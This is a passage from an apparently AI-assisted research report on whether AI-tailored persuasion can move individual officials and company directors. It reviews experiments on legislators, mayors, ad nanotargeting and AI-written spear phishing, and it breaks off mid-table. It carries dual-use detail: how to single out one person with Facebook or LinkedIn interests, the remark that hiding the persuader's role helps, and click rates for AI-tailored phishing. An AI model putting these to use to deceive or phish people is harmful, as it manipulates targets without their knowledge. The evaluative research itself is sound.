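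*Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012) offers the most direct evidence that individuals respond differently to persuasion. In the study, 179 students rated science-fiction novels, most of which came with a short sales pitch, such as a claim that the book was popular. The popularity claims raised ratings on average, but their estimated effect was negative for 41% of the students. The researchers thought 41% was probably too high, because each student saw only two popularity claims and may have disliked the books that came with them. By a stricter test, the claims significantly lowered ratings for 23 students, about 13%.

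In a second experiment, 70 students rated books in three sessions a week apart. The students still varied in how they responded to each kind of pitch, so passing moods could not explain most of the variation. Yet personality questionnaires accounted for only a small part of it.

Both sets of findings could be correct. Political groups could respond alike on average while the individuals in them respond differently, for reasons that neither party nor personality reveals. This would be awkward for the executive, because the director would have her own pattern of responses and her profile would mostly fail to show it. He would have to learn it by watching how she reacts. (A sales pitch for a novel is also very different from a case for a merger, so her pattern with one might not carry over to the other.)

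### Choosing the best of ten memos

A simple model shows how much a good prediction could be worth. Suppose an AI writes *k* different memos for the director. Each would move her support by some amount, and these true effects have a standard deviation of σ points. The AI predicts the effect of each memo, and its predictions have a correlation of *r* with the true effects. The executive sends the memo with the highest prediction. Compared with sending one at random, his expected gain is

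r × σ × e(k),

where e(k) is the expected maximum of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chosen memo's prediction is on average e(k) standard deviations above the mean prediction. If the predictions were perfect, its true effect would be e(k) × σ points above the mean too. Imperfect predictions deliver only the fraction *r* of that. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict the gain from choosing parents by an imperfect measure of their quality.

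With ten memos, e(k) is 1.54. The table assumes that σ is 3 points.

| Correlation *r* | Gain with 10 memos | Gain with 100 memos | Gain with 1,000 memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 points | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.3 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.9 | 4.2 points | 6.8 points | 8.8 points |

With ten memos, better prediction could therefore triple the gain, from 1.4 points to 4.2. The formula assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and that the memos make different arguments, since choosing among ten rewordings of one argument would gain much less. It also assumes that the predictions are as reliable for the most promising memo as for the rest, and that an unusually well-chosen memo doesn't make the director suspicious.

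Nobody has measured *r* or σ for an official or a company director. The closest figures come from other people and other tasks. Peng and colleagues' correlation of about 0.2 measures how well twins distinguish between people, not how well an AI ranks memos for one person, as *r* does. The 2 percentage points that Coppock and colleagues found for vote choice measure how much average effects vary across experiments. If both numbers held for the director, choosing from ten memos would gain the executive 0.6 percentage points.

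The formula also overstates the value of the profile, because it compares the chosen memo with a random one. Some memos are better than others, and the executive can find out which without knowing anything about her. Suppose that half of the variance in the effects comes from differences between memos that affect everyone alike, and half from her own reactions. If the executive tested the ten memos thoroughly on strangers, their average effects would correlate at √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the effects on her, and choosing the memo with the highest average would gain him 3.3 points. A perfect profile of her would gain him 4.6, only about 1.35 more than testing on strangers. If people respond in parallel, as Coppock argues, the profile would add nothing.

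One part of the 76,977-person study came close to testing this kind of selection. A second model chose among draft replies, and letting it see the participant's information added less than 1 point. If the model had chosen only once, from 12 drafts (e(k) = 1.63), that gain would mean the information raised *r* × σ by less than about 0.6, or *r* by less than 0.2 if σ is 3. The comparison is loose because the model chose repeatedly during a conversation, and drafts of the same reply probably differ less than ten separate memos do.

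The third premise, about spending, is plainly true. A campaign that spends a dollar on each of a million voters could spend all of that money on one person. The executive's money could buy more memos, a better model, or interviews with people who have worked with the director, like those the CIA relied on for Sadat.

But extra spending has diminishing returns. Going from 10 memos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain, and it would be hard to find 1,000 different arguments for one merger. Better predictions would help more, but the director has voted on only two earlier acquisitions, and more spending can't add to that record. Cheap AI also narrows the gap between her and the voters. If it costs only a few dollars for a model to read everything a person has written, a campaign can afford to do that for many more people.

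### One director and one relationship

Campaigns can test a message before they rely on it. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. The executive can't run a trial on the director without starting to persuade her. He could show his memos to other retired bank examiners, but he would only learn how they respond on average.

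He also has less room for error, because the director may remember for years that he tried to handle her. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that he would lose 15 points of support if she noticed the tailoring. If tailoring otherwise gains 1.4 points, it is worth doing only if the chance of her noticing is below about 9%. At a gain of 4.2 points, the limit rises to 28%. Anyone who wants to use a profile on a colleague has to make a similar estimate.

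There is little evidence on what happens when people notice the tailoring. *Means based adaptive persuasive systems* (2011) reports that disclosing an intention to persuade can reduce compliance. In the virtual-reality experiment, Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing halfway through, and the sensing chatbot's lead in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. The disclosure always came at the same moment, so participants may have been getting tired of the chatbots. The researchers found no detectable change in how far opinions moved. The director might likewise think less of the executive's methods and still accept his argument, but the executive will need her goodwill after this vote.

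Other features of targeting one person help the persuader. Hölbling and colleagues note that most studies of AI persuasion use a single static message, whereas persuasion in marketing and politics often builds up over repeated contact. The executive can send a short note about borrowing in March, see how the director replies, and adjust what he says about pensions in April. He can then draw on her past reactions, the kind of evidence that helped most in the study of smokers. But each reply is ambiguous, and she is also learning about him.

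The persuader can also choose when to make his case, perhaps waiting until the company's lenders have confirmed that it can carry the extra debt. None of the persuasion experiments described so far allowed this. Coppock and colleagues found that the same advert worked about equally well at different points in the 2016 campaign, but an advert about a famous candidate has no equivalent of the lenders' confirmation.

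Finally, he may not need this particular director, because four of the nine already support the merger and any of the other five could give him his majority. If he can predict even roughly who will move furthest, he can use the same formula to estimate the gain from choosing whom to persuade. Suppose the effect of his best memo varies across directors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and his predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the actual effects. Choosing the most promising of five directors then gains 0.3 × 5 × 1.16 ≈ 1.7 points over choosing one at random. With 50 legislators to choose from, the gain would be 3.4 points.

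Gelman and colleagues describe medical researchers doing something similar when they limit a trial to the patients most likely to respond, which raises the average effect. But nobody is trying to reverse the drug's effects in those patients, whereas a director who is easy for the executive to persuade may be just as easy for the executive's opponents to win back. She may also be so opposed at the start that even a large shift would not change her vote.

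### How to test the argument

A good test would use people who make consequential decisions and have long records, such as retired directors and local councillors. They would agree to receive persuasive messages, hand over their past writings, and explain in their own words why they made certain decisions. Over several months, each would decide a dozen cases with real stakes, such as how to divide a charitable fund.

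Before each decision, the participant would rate the options, read one memo and rate the options again. The same model would write every memo but would not converse with the participant. Each participant would receive a randomly chosen version of the memo for each case. Comparisons between different versions would test different parts of the executive's argument.

| Memo based on the person's full record, compared with | What a clear advantage would suggest |
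|---|---|
| The untailored memo that worked best on strangers | Deep tailoring beats a strong general argument |
| A memo based on age, party and occupation | Earlier experiments used too little data |
| A memo based on another participant's full record | The memo works because it fits this person |
| A memo based on the same record but a much smaller budget | Spending more on one person pays off |

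The first comparison matters most, since a mismatched memo is an easy one to beat.

The study could also estimate the missing numbers in the formula. For some cases, the AI would write ten memos and predict the effect of each, and the researchers would send one at random. If they measure the predictions in standard deviations, the slope of the results against the predictions estimates r × σ. Adding each memo's average effect on strangers to the analysis would show how much of the AI's success came from information about the person and how much from identifying memos that work on people in general.

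These sample size estimates again assume that final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for starting ratings, and that each person reads the fully tailored memo for six cases and the best untailored one for the other six. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 4.2 points, the study would need about 356 decisions with each type of memo, or 60 people. Detecting a gain of 1.4 points would take about 530 people. Testing the other comparisons would take more people, and Gelman and colleagues warn that finding out who gains more than others can take 16 times the sample needed to detect an average effect.

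Even then, the researchers could not tell how much tailoring had moved any one participant. An estimate for her alone would rest on six decisions of each kind, with a standard error of 20 × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 11.5 points, far larger than the gains in question. Reducing the error to 2 points would require her to decide 400 cases, and by then the order of the memos and her growing familiarity with them would also be affecting her decisions.

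## How officials and directors respond to persuasion

The AI experiments described so far tested members of the public, who had little at stake. A legislator or company director usually knows more about the subject, has to answer for the decision, and constantly hears from people who want something. Such people therefore seem likely to be harder to persuade. Researchers have tested this on legislators, mayors and aid officials, often by randomly choosing whom to approach. The evidence on company directors is weaker.

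### Whether powerful people are different

In the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, people examine an argument closely when they are motivated and able to. Otherwise they rely more on surface cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested this in 1981 on students who heard a proposal to make everyone at their university pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some thought the exam might start the next year, in time to affect them, and others thought it was ten years away. The quality of the arguments made more difference to the students who might have to take the exam, while the expertise of the source made more difference to the rest.

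The director in the merger example cares how the merger turns out and can read a balance sheet. On this theory, a strong argument should persuade her more than it would a stranger, and a weak one less, so she is not harder to persuade in general. Explaining the deal with analogies from bank examination should have little effect on her, but a good answer to her worry about borrowing could have a large one.

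According to the persuasion knowledge model, which the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, people learn over a lifetime how persuaders work, and recognizing a tactic changes how they respond to it. A shopper who realizes that a compliment is part of a sales pitch stops hearing it as a compliment. Directors and legislators have had more practice at this than most people, and they may notice when a memo echoes their own speeches too closely. But noticing an attempt to persuade doesn't always lead to resistance. A director expects an executive who wants a merger to argue for it, and she might think better of him for preparing properly.

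Neither theory predicts how large the difference between officials and the public should be. In a 2022 meta-analysis, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared how political elites and ordinary people responded to 162 experimental treatments. He concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. The groups do hold different opinions, but many of those differences come from who tends to join the elite, not from expertise.

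Officials also show common biases. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals*, report experiments on staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development. The staff responded differently to the same outcomes depending on whether the researchers described them as gains or losses. They also showed confirmation bias, reading evidence in ways that suited their ideology. *The Biases of Policymakers*, which reports experiments on staff from the same two organizations, adds that past spending they could not recover influenced their decisions. It describes them as biased in much the same way as "average individuals".

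Knowing about a policy may offer a little protection against AI persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among the others. But 5.4 points is still a large lead, and people who know about a policy may respond differently from those who have to vote on it.

### A staffer's briefings

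Good information can change what a legislator does, at least when she has little of it. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) reports an experiment in the lower house of an American state legislature. A staffer for the house's veterans caucus briefed members one at a time on pending bills to help military veterans. The study covered 76 members and 16 bills, and the staffer briefed each member on roughly four bills chosen at random. He explained the problem each bill addressed, what it would cost and how it would change the law, but he did not endorse any bill or mention who else supported it.

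Members cosponsored, or publicly added their names in support of, 13.5% of the bills they had heard about and 8.1% of the others. The difference is 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 9.6).

Members appear to have responded to the content of the briefings rather than simply becoming more agreeable. One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed the bill. Members who had heard about this bill were 16 points less likely to cosponsor it and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though its sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. This result is only suggestive, because Zelizer picked the bill out afterwards.

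The briefing had the most effect on members who already tended to support the bill's sponsor. It raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7% among members with an average record of backing the sponsor's other bills, but made hardly any difference among those who rarely backed the sponsor. Similarly, in the petition experiments described in the earlier section on AI persuasion, most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed.

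The setting also helped, because the staffer was supplying something members could not easily get elsewhere. The legislature had abolished its veterans committee some years earlier, and none of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. After the committee closed, the share of veterans bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. By contrast, a director who has to vote on a merger will probably already have a thick file from the company's bankers and lawyers.

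Zelizer's experiment also shows how hard it is to measure persuasion in one person. He had 16 decisions from each legislator, four of them after a briefing, but his estimate for an individual legislator reached statistical significance only when the effect approached 50 percentage points. Legislators also influence one another, and Zelizer (2019) argues in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that persuading one can change the positions of several others.

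### The same facts from a lobbyist

The following year, the same staffer repeated the briefings while a lobbyist gave the same information to other members. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports this experiment, the first of four in two state legislatures. The lobbyist was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and knew many of its members. He met 22 of the 24 members he was supposed to brief.

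The other three experiments took place in a Northern state with a more professional legislature. A private college's in-house lobbyist, and later the president of an association of colleges, emailed legislators about education funding and asked them to tweet their support. In the two experiments with the college lobbyist, every legislator received the request, and a randomly chosen group also received a one-page research report on each issue.

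The next table shows how often legislators publicly supported the bills or funding. The effects account for differences in the bills' popularity, and the intervals come from the standard errors that Camp and colleagues report.

| Persuader | Measure of support | Without briefing | With briefing | Effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
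| Caucus staffer, 2016 | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 26.7% | +4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| Association president, 2018 | Tweets | 0% | 0% | 0 |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists but accept it from a nonpartisan staffer. This experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be right. By chance, the staffer's briefings included a disproportionate share of two popular bills. Adjusting for this reduced his apparent effect from more than 10 points to 4, which chance could explain. Chance could also explain the difference of about 5 points between the staffer and the advocate. The best evidence for the staffer's effect is that he had achieved about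 the same result the year before, with a much smaller margin of error.

The evidence from tweets is weaker, because hardly anyone tweeted. In 2016 the researchers counted six supportive tweets without the report and three with it, each out of 210 possible cases. In 2017 the counts were seven and five. Camp and colleagues report that briefing legislators in both years did not help, but that finding compares one supportive tweet with two. Experiments like these could easily miss a rise from 3% to 4%.

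They would probably have detected a large effect, though. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and colleagues in which lobbying legislators' aides raised public support by 12 points. The lobbying worked only when the lobbyist took the aide out to dinner, not when they talked in the capitol building.

Timing may also explain the null results. The lobbyists in these experiments arrived after the bills were drafted, and Camp and colleagues suggest that lobbying may have more influence earlier, when people are still deciding what a bill will contain. Similarly, the executive could settle the terms after asking the director what protection the pension fund would need, or he could settle them first and then send her a persuasive memo.

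A more general reason to expect small effects is that lobbyists, party leaders, journalists and voters all try to influence the same legislator, often in opposite directions. She has to ignore most of them most of the time. As Camp and colleagues point out, these influences can't all have large and consistent effects on her positions.

### Discounting an interested source

A legislator doesn't need to be irrational to respond differently to the same facts from a lobbyist and a staffer. Suppose the director thinks there is a 50% chance that the merger would be good for the company. She believes the executive would recommend every good merger, but also 80% of bad ones, because he wants to run a bigger company. When he recommends this one, the probability that it is good rises only to

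1 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 56%.

Now suppose she hears the same recommendation from a retired colleague with nothing to gain, who would recommend 80% of good mergers and 20% of bad ones. The probability rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%.

These numbers are invented, but they show why better writing may not help the executive much. If the director believes the executive would also send her an excellent memo about a bad merger, she learns little from the memo's quality. AI could make this problem worse because a model can now produce a careful memo for any deal in minutes. When such a memo took a week of work, it was at least some evidence that its author took the deal seriously.

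The calculation covers only the executive's recommendation. A fact the director can check, such as a letter from the lenders confirming the terms of the debt, is equally useful to her whoever sends it. Camp and colleagues note that lobbyists' information may have more effect when legislators can verify it, or when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. Both conditions hold for the executive, who will need the director's trust again, so he has a reason to send her things she can verify, including the bad news about the pension fund.

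A less scrupulous executive might instead hide his part in the memo or have someone she trusts deliver it. In this example, successfully hiding his involvement would help him far more than slightly improving the argument.

### Voters and donors

Legislators also respond to evidence about who cares about a bill. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) studied a campaign for a Michigan bill that would have required every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A nonprofit group phoned local residents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator for free. The researchers randomly chose which legislators to target and aimed for each to receive 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks.

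Targeting a legislator for calls from residents raised the probability of support for the bill by about 12 percentage points. The calls may have changed some legislators' views about bullying, but it seems more likely that they changed legislators' beliefs about their voters, because a short call from a resident contains little policy analysis. Camp and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan that supports this explanation. Calls from an interest group's own staff had no effect on legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

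Someone trying to influence a legislator may find information about her district more useful than a profile of her personality. A company director has no district, but a letter from the company's pensioners might influence her in a similar way.

Donors have an advantage at an earlier stage, in getting access to officials. In the summer of 2013, the liberal group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, who wanted their representative to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. All the members who planned to attend had donated to political campaigns. The emails to about a third of the offices, chosen at random, called them "local campaign donors", and the rest called them "local constituents". *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, compares the meetings that the offices offered.

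| Most senior person at the meeting | Described as donors | Described as constituents |
|---|---|---|
| Representative or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official, including legislative directors and deputy chiefs of staff | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more senior officials. The differences are based on small numbers (12.5% of the donor group is eight offices), although chance would rarely produce gaps as large as those for senior officials. The emails never claimed that anyone had donated to the representative whose office received them. Kalla and Broockman suggest that an office might hope for a future donation, or take past donations as a sign of what someone knows or believes.

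The experiment measured access and provides almost no evidence about persuasion. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and some of them had never answered the request. Still, an outsider trying to persuade a member of Congress may gain more from reaching her than from refining his message.

### Mayors and aid officials

Mayors resemble company executives more than legislators do, because mayors can often adopt a policy without assembling a majority. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities, run in partnership with an association that represents them.

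The first experiment tested whether evidence changes officials' beliefs. It involved 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors. Each guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Many then saw the result of a real study and guessed again. The new guess can be written as

new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief + *w* × study result,

where *w* is the weight the official gives to the study. An official who ignores the study has a *w* of 0, and one who adopts its result completely has a *w* of 1.

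On average, officials gave the studies substantial weight, but about a quarter did not change their guesses at all. Hjort and colleagues found no sign that officials gave more weight to results that supported what they already thought. Banuri and colleagues did find this confirmation bias among aid officials, perhaps because some of their questions touched more on ideology than a programme for young children does.

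The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the difference was probably smaller than it should have been. Under standard assumptions, a rational learner's ratio *w*/(1 − *w*) should be proportional to a study's number of participants. A study in Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one in Jamaica, but the officials' ratio was only 1.8 times as high. One American study had 37.9 times as many participants as another, but the ratio was only 5.4 times as high.

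Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar weakness in experiments run with two development banks, in which policymakers paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals. Policymakers also started out more optimistic and more certain about development programmes than practitioners or researchers did, despite saying they knew less about the programmes. Participants updated their beliefs more on good news than on bad, which Hjort and colleagues did not find among the Brazilian officials.

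If directors reason the same way, the executive could impress one almost as much with a result from three successful mergers as with a result from a hundred. The executive wouldn't need a profile of the director to do this, and the director can protect herself by asking how many cases a figure comes from.

The second Brazilian experiment measured what mayors did. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited some of the 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. The researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent such reminders. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality did so by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points.

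Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the effect of an invitation was about 4 points (10.3 × 0.379). This is the more useful figure for a persuader who can't make people attend. The mayors' tax officials gave similar answers to the mayors, so the mayors probably weren't just saying what the researchers hoped to hear.

Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial. The mayors trusted the organization that hosted the session and had the power to act on what they heard, and the presenter had nothing to sell. The college lobbyist, by contrast, was asking legislators to take a public position on funding that would benefit his employer. These differences could explain much of the gap between the two results, though no experiment has varied them one at a time. A merger is expensive and hard to reverse, and the person recommending it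 to the director has a lot to gain. In those respects, she is more like the legislators who ignored the lobbyists than the mayors.

Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that the session worked by reminding mayors that the letters existed. A recommendation without evidence might have worked just as well.

### Letters written by AI

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested how American state legislators respond to AI-written emails. They sent roughly 7,000 legislators more than 30,000 emails about six policy issues, some written by GPT-3 and the others by students. Legislators replied to the AI's emails less often, but the difference was less than two percentage points.

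The experiment measured replies, not votes, and a reply can mean very little. When the college lobbyist emailed legislators, several sent back form letters that thanked him for sharing his views and praised education without taking a position on the funding. Kreps and Kriner's result suggests that legislative offices treated most of the AI's letters as ordinary mail, but it doesn't show that any letter changed a legislator's mind.

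The result also predates current models. They write far better than GPT-3 did, but legislators' staff now have more reason to suspect that a machine wrote a letter. The Michigan calls probably worked because each one came from a real voter who had taken a few minutes to make it. If AI can easily imitate such voters, offices may start to discount all letters, including those from real constituents. Inventing a voter is also deceptive, as is impersonating an official.

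Researchers would have to let AI argue with officials about real decisions, and record what the officials did, to find out whether it can persuade them. The lobbyists, staffers and presenters in the experiments on officials were human, so those results can't simply be combined with the results for AI. If a lobbyist fails because legislators distrust his motives, an AI arguing for the same client may fail for the same reason, however many facts it supplies.

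### Company directors

The evidence on directors rests on surveys and correlations, much of it from the management scholar James Westphal's research on how chief executives influence their boards. For *Board Games* (1998), he surveyed chief executives and outside directors of large American companies. When boards became formally more independent of management, chief executives tended to use more persuasion and ingratiation, which includes flattery, favours and expressing agreement. Those who did so tended to fare better in the board's decisions about pay and strategy.

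In *The Pacification of Institutional Investors* (2008), Westphal and Michael Bednar found a similar pattern among large investors. The more chief executives had flattered and lobbied fund managers, the less likely the managers were to use their power as shareholders to press for changes that chief executives usually resist.

Unlike the experiments on legislators and mayors, these studies did not randomize who received flattery. A chief executive whose board already likes him may find it easier to flatter the directors and may also get better pay, even if the flattery achieves nothing. Conversely, if chief executives flatter most when their jobs are in danger, flattery will look less effective than it is. Surveys can also be inaccurate because people may not notice flattery or may not admit to using it.

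Westphal's findings do not necessarily conflict with the experiment in which people talked aloud with GPT-4o, where the AI's accommodating behaviour was not associated with how far their opinions moved. Those conversations lasted about ten minutes, and the participants had no reason to please the machine. A chief executive and a director may work together for years. The director may want to keep her seat on the board or avoid a quarrel with someone she likes, and either could affect her vote without changing what she thinks of the merger.

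An AI could help the executive with this kind of influence by reminding him to ask the director's advice or by suggesting which of her past decisions to praise. He would still have to do much of the work himself, since he is the one who meets with her. She has also watched many executives try to charm a board, so if he uses praise that a model has drawn from her old speeches, she may recognize it as another attempt.

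The director can also ask the board to hire an adviser whose fee doesn't depend on the deal. This would put the adviser in the same position as the retired colleague in the earlier calculation.

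## Reaching one person and getting a single action

Some persuaders only need the target to click a link, take a call or approve a payment, whatever she believes. Tailoring looks much more useful for this than for changing opinions. In the 76,977-person study of opinions, tailoring accounted for less than a twentieth of the AI's effect. In the largest experiment on AI-tailored phishing, tailored emails got between about 1.5 and 2.7 times as many clicks as generic ones, depending on the emails and recipients compared.

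A message also has to reach its target. The executive in the merger example can walk down the corridor to see the director. An outsider can't, but for some years online advertising offered a cheap way to reach one chosen person.

### Adverts with an audience of one

Facebook guesses each user's interests, such as Italian food, and lets advertisers combine them to define an audience. A long enough list will describe only one person. González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021), in *Unique on Facebook*, estimated how long the list has to be. They took the interests Facebook had assigned to 2,390 users and looked up how many people in 50 countries shared various combinations of them. A user's four rarest interests, or 22 chosen at random, would single that user out among 1.5 billion people with 90% probability.

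In late 2020 the researchers tried this on three of themselves. They ran 21 advertising campaigns, seven for each person. Each campaign used between 5 and 22 of the person's interests, chosen at random.

| Interests used | Campaigns | Reached only the target | People reached by each of the other campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 7 or 9 | 9 | 0 | 743 to 89,328 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 152 and 201 |
| 18 | 3 | 2 | 92 |
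| 20 or 22 | 6 | 6 | None |

The nine successful campaigns cost €0.12 altogether. Each took between 44 minutes and about 32 hours to show the target the advert.

An outsider would have found this harder because they would have had to guess which interests Facebook had assigned to each target, while the researchers could choose from the full list. The experiment tested only whether the adverts reached their targets. The three targets had agreed to click on every advert they saw, so their clicks don't measure persuasion. The adverts could also reveal the targeting, because Facebook let users open a window explaining why they were seeing an advert. In this experiment, the window listed every interest the researchers had used.

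LinkedIn is better suited to reaching a company director, because people list their skills and location on their own profiles. Merino, González-Cabañas and colleagues found in *Analysis and Implementation of Nanotargeting on LinkedIn Based on Publicly Available Non-PII* (2023) that a user's location combined with either five rare skills or 13 random ones had a 75% probability of being unique to that user. Their later presentation, *Nanotargeting on LinkedIn* (2025), reports that 12 of 15 test campaigns reached only the target.

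LinkedIn seems to have closed this route. It ignored the researchers' report at first, but Merino and colleagues say it had fixed the problem by November 2023. Facebook shut the account the researchers had used a few days after the 2020 experiment, without saying why. They had also used that account for other research that queried Facebook's systems heavily, so the adverts may not have been the reason.

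Meta, which owns Facebook, now often treats the interests an advertiser picks as a hint about whom to reach, according to *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)*, a post by the advertising consultant Jon Loomer. Where that applies, a list of 22 interests no longer confines an advert to one person. The change doesn't affect every campaign, and the separate method that researchers demonstrated in 2018 relied on contact details instead of interests. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 experiment since the change, so it is uncertain whether an advertiser could still reach one person this way on Facebook.

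The evidence that such adverts persuade anyone consists of anecdotes, two of which González-Cabañas and colleagues retell. In 2009 a marketer named Dave Kerpen used his wife's age, employer and city to show her an advert saying that he missed her. Another marketer, Michael Harf, aimed adverts at a potential client. But the client had already said he was interested in leaving his current agency, so he was not a difficult target.

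### The adverts for Jeremy Corbyn

The best-known political case comes from Britain's 2017 general election. Tom Baldwin, who had been communications director for the previous Labour leader, Ed Miliband, described it in his book *Ctrl Alt Delete*. Jeremy Corbyn wanted the party to pay for Facebook adverts that staff at its headquarters disliked, including some to encourage voter registration. According to Baldwin, the staff spent about £5,000 showing the adverts to Corbyn's aides and allies and some sympathetic journalists. Corbyn's team saw the adverts and assumed the whole country was seeing them too.

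PoliticsHome's *Labour HQ 'spent £5,000 tricking Jeremy Corbyn' in Facebook ad ruse* and The Drum's *Labour duped own leader with targeted Facebook ads, new book claims* (2018) both take the story from the book, which quotes an unnamed Labour official, and neither confirms it independently. A source on Corbyn's side complained to the Sunday Times about "uncooperative senior staff", which suggests that people around him found the story believable but isn't evidence that the staff did it.

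If the story is true, the staff changed what Corbyn believed without giving him an argument. The adverts were his own, and the staff misled him only about who else could see them, which is deception under the definitions at the start of this report. The same method would also work on a director who treats the adverts she sees as a sign of what shareholders are hearing.

Corbyn was probably an easier target than most voters, because the officials deceiving him controlled the budget and knew exactly which adverts he had asked for and whose opinions he would hear. A stranger with the same advertising tools would have had none of those advantages. This weakens Baldwin's claim to The Times that if a party leader's own officials can trick him like this, "voters themselves stand little chance".

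### Tailored phishing

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into clicking a link or handing over information, and spear phishing emails are tailored to the recipient. Researchers can observe how people respond to these emails in an experiment, but can only ask them about it in a survey. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), for example, used a survey to compare how convincing participants found phishing messages with different amounts of detail about their work. The participants knew that the messages were simulated, so their answers can't be used to estimate how often one would succeed in a real inbox.

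*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) is the largest field test of AI-tailored phishing. The researchers sent harmless phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. An AI system tailored emails to 3,310 of them, using what it could find about each person online. A senior researcher did the same for another 100 people, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else got a generic email, either a human-written password warning or an AI-written survey invitation. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining the exercise.

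The researcher's tailored emails got clicks from 24.2% of recipients, and the AI's tailored emails got clicks from 10.0%. Generic emails got clicks from 4.1% when people wrote them and 3.7% when AI did. Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI tailoring nearly triples the click rate.

That probably overstates the effect, because the AI could tailor emails only to staff with some information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff with none. But the researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people with information online. The next table groups recipients by how much the AI could write about them.

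| Length of the AI's profile | Tailored by AI | Generic, written by AI | Generic, written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing found online | None sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Short | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among people with information online, the generic emails got clicks from about 6% on average, and the tailored ones from 10.4%. (The 10.0% figure includes emails that never arrived, which the generic figures leave out.) Tailoring added about 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 7. This is still a large gain, an increase of about three-quarters.

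Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tailoring, because the emails were about different things. The tailored ones tended to be conference invitations, proposals to collaborate and similar academic business. The password warning closely resembled emails from the university's earlier training exercises, so some staff may have recognized it. Academics may also be more willing to click on a conference invitation than on a survey, even when the conference has little to do with them. None of the recipients got an email tailored to somebody else, which would have helped test this.

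The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to persuading powerful people. Tailoring made hardly any difference for people with the longest profiles, and a senator or a prominent director would have a longer profile than almost anyone at a university. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the AI paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details when it had more material, but the differences they measured were small. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% for shorter ones. People with long profiles may also be more careful, perhaps because they get more unsolicited email. They clicked slightly less often on the generic emails too, although chance could explain that.

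A stronger model might have used the long profiles better. The researchers used small open models that they could run on their own computers, partly to protect the staff's privacy. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than those models.

### AI against human experts

The weakness of the models may also explain why the human researcher did so much better than the AI. The researcher emailed only 100 people, so the true click rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 33%, but even 16% is well above the AI's 10%.

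Other experiments have compared AI with human expertise and reached different results. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested emails written by GPT-4 against emails people designed with a set of rules called the V-Triad. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, compared tailored emails from newer models with those from human experts.

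| Experiment | People | Generic email | Written by AI | Designed by people with expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
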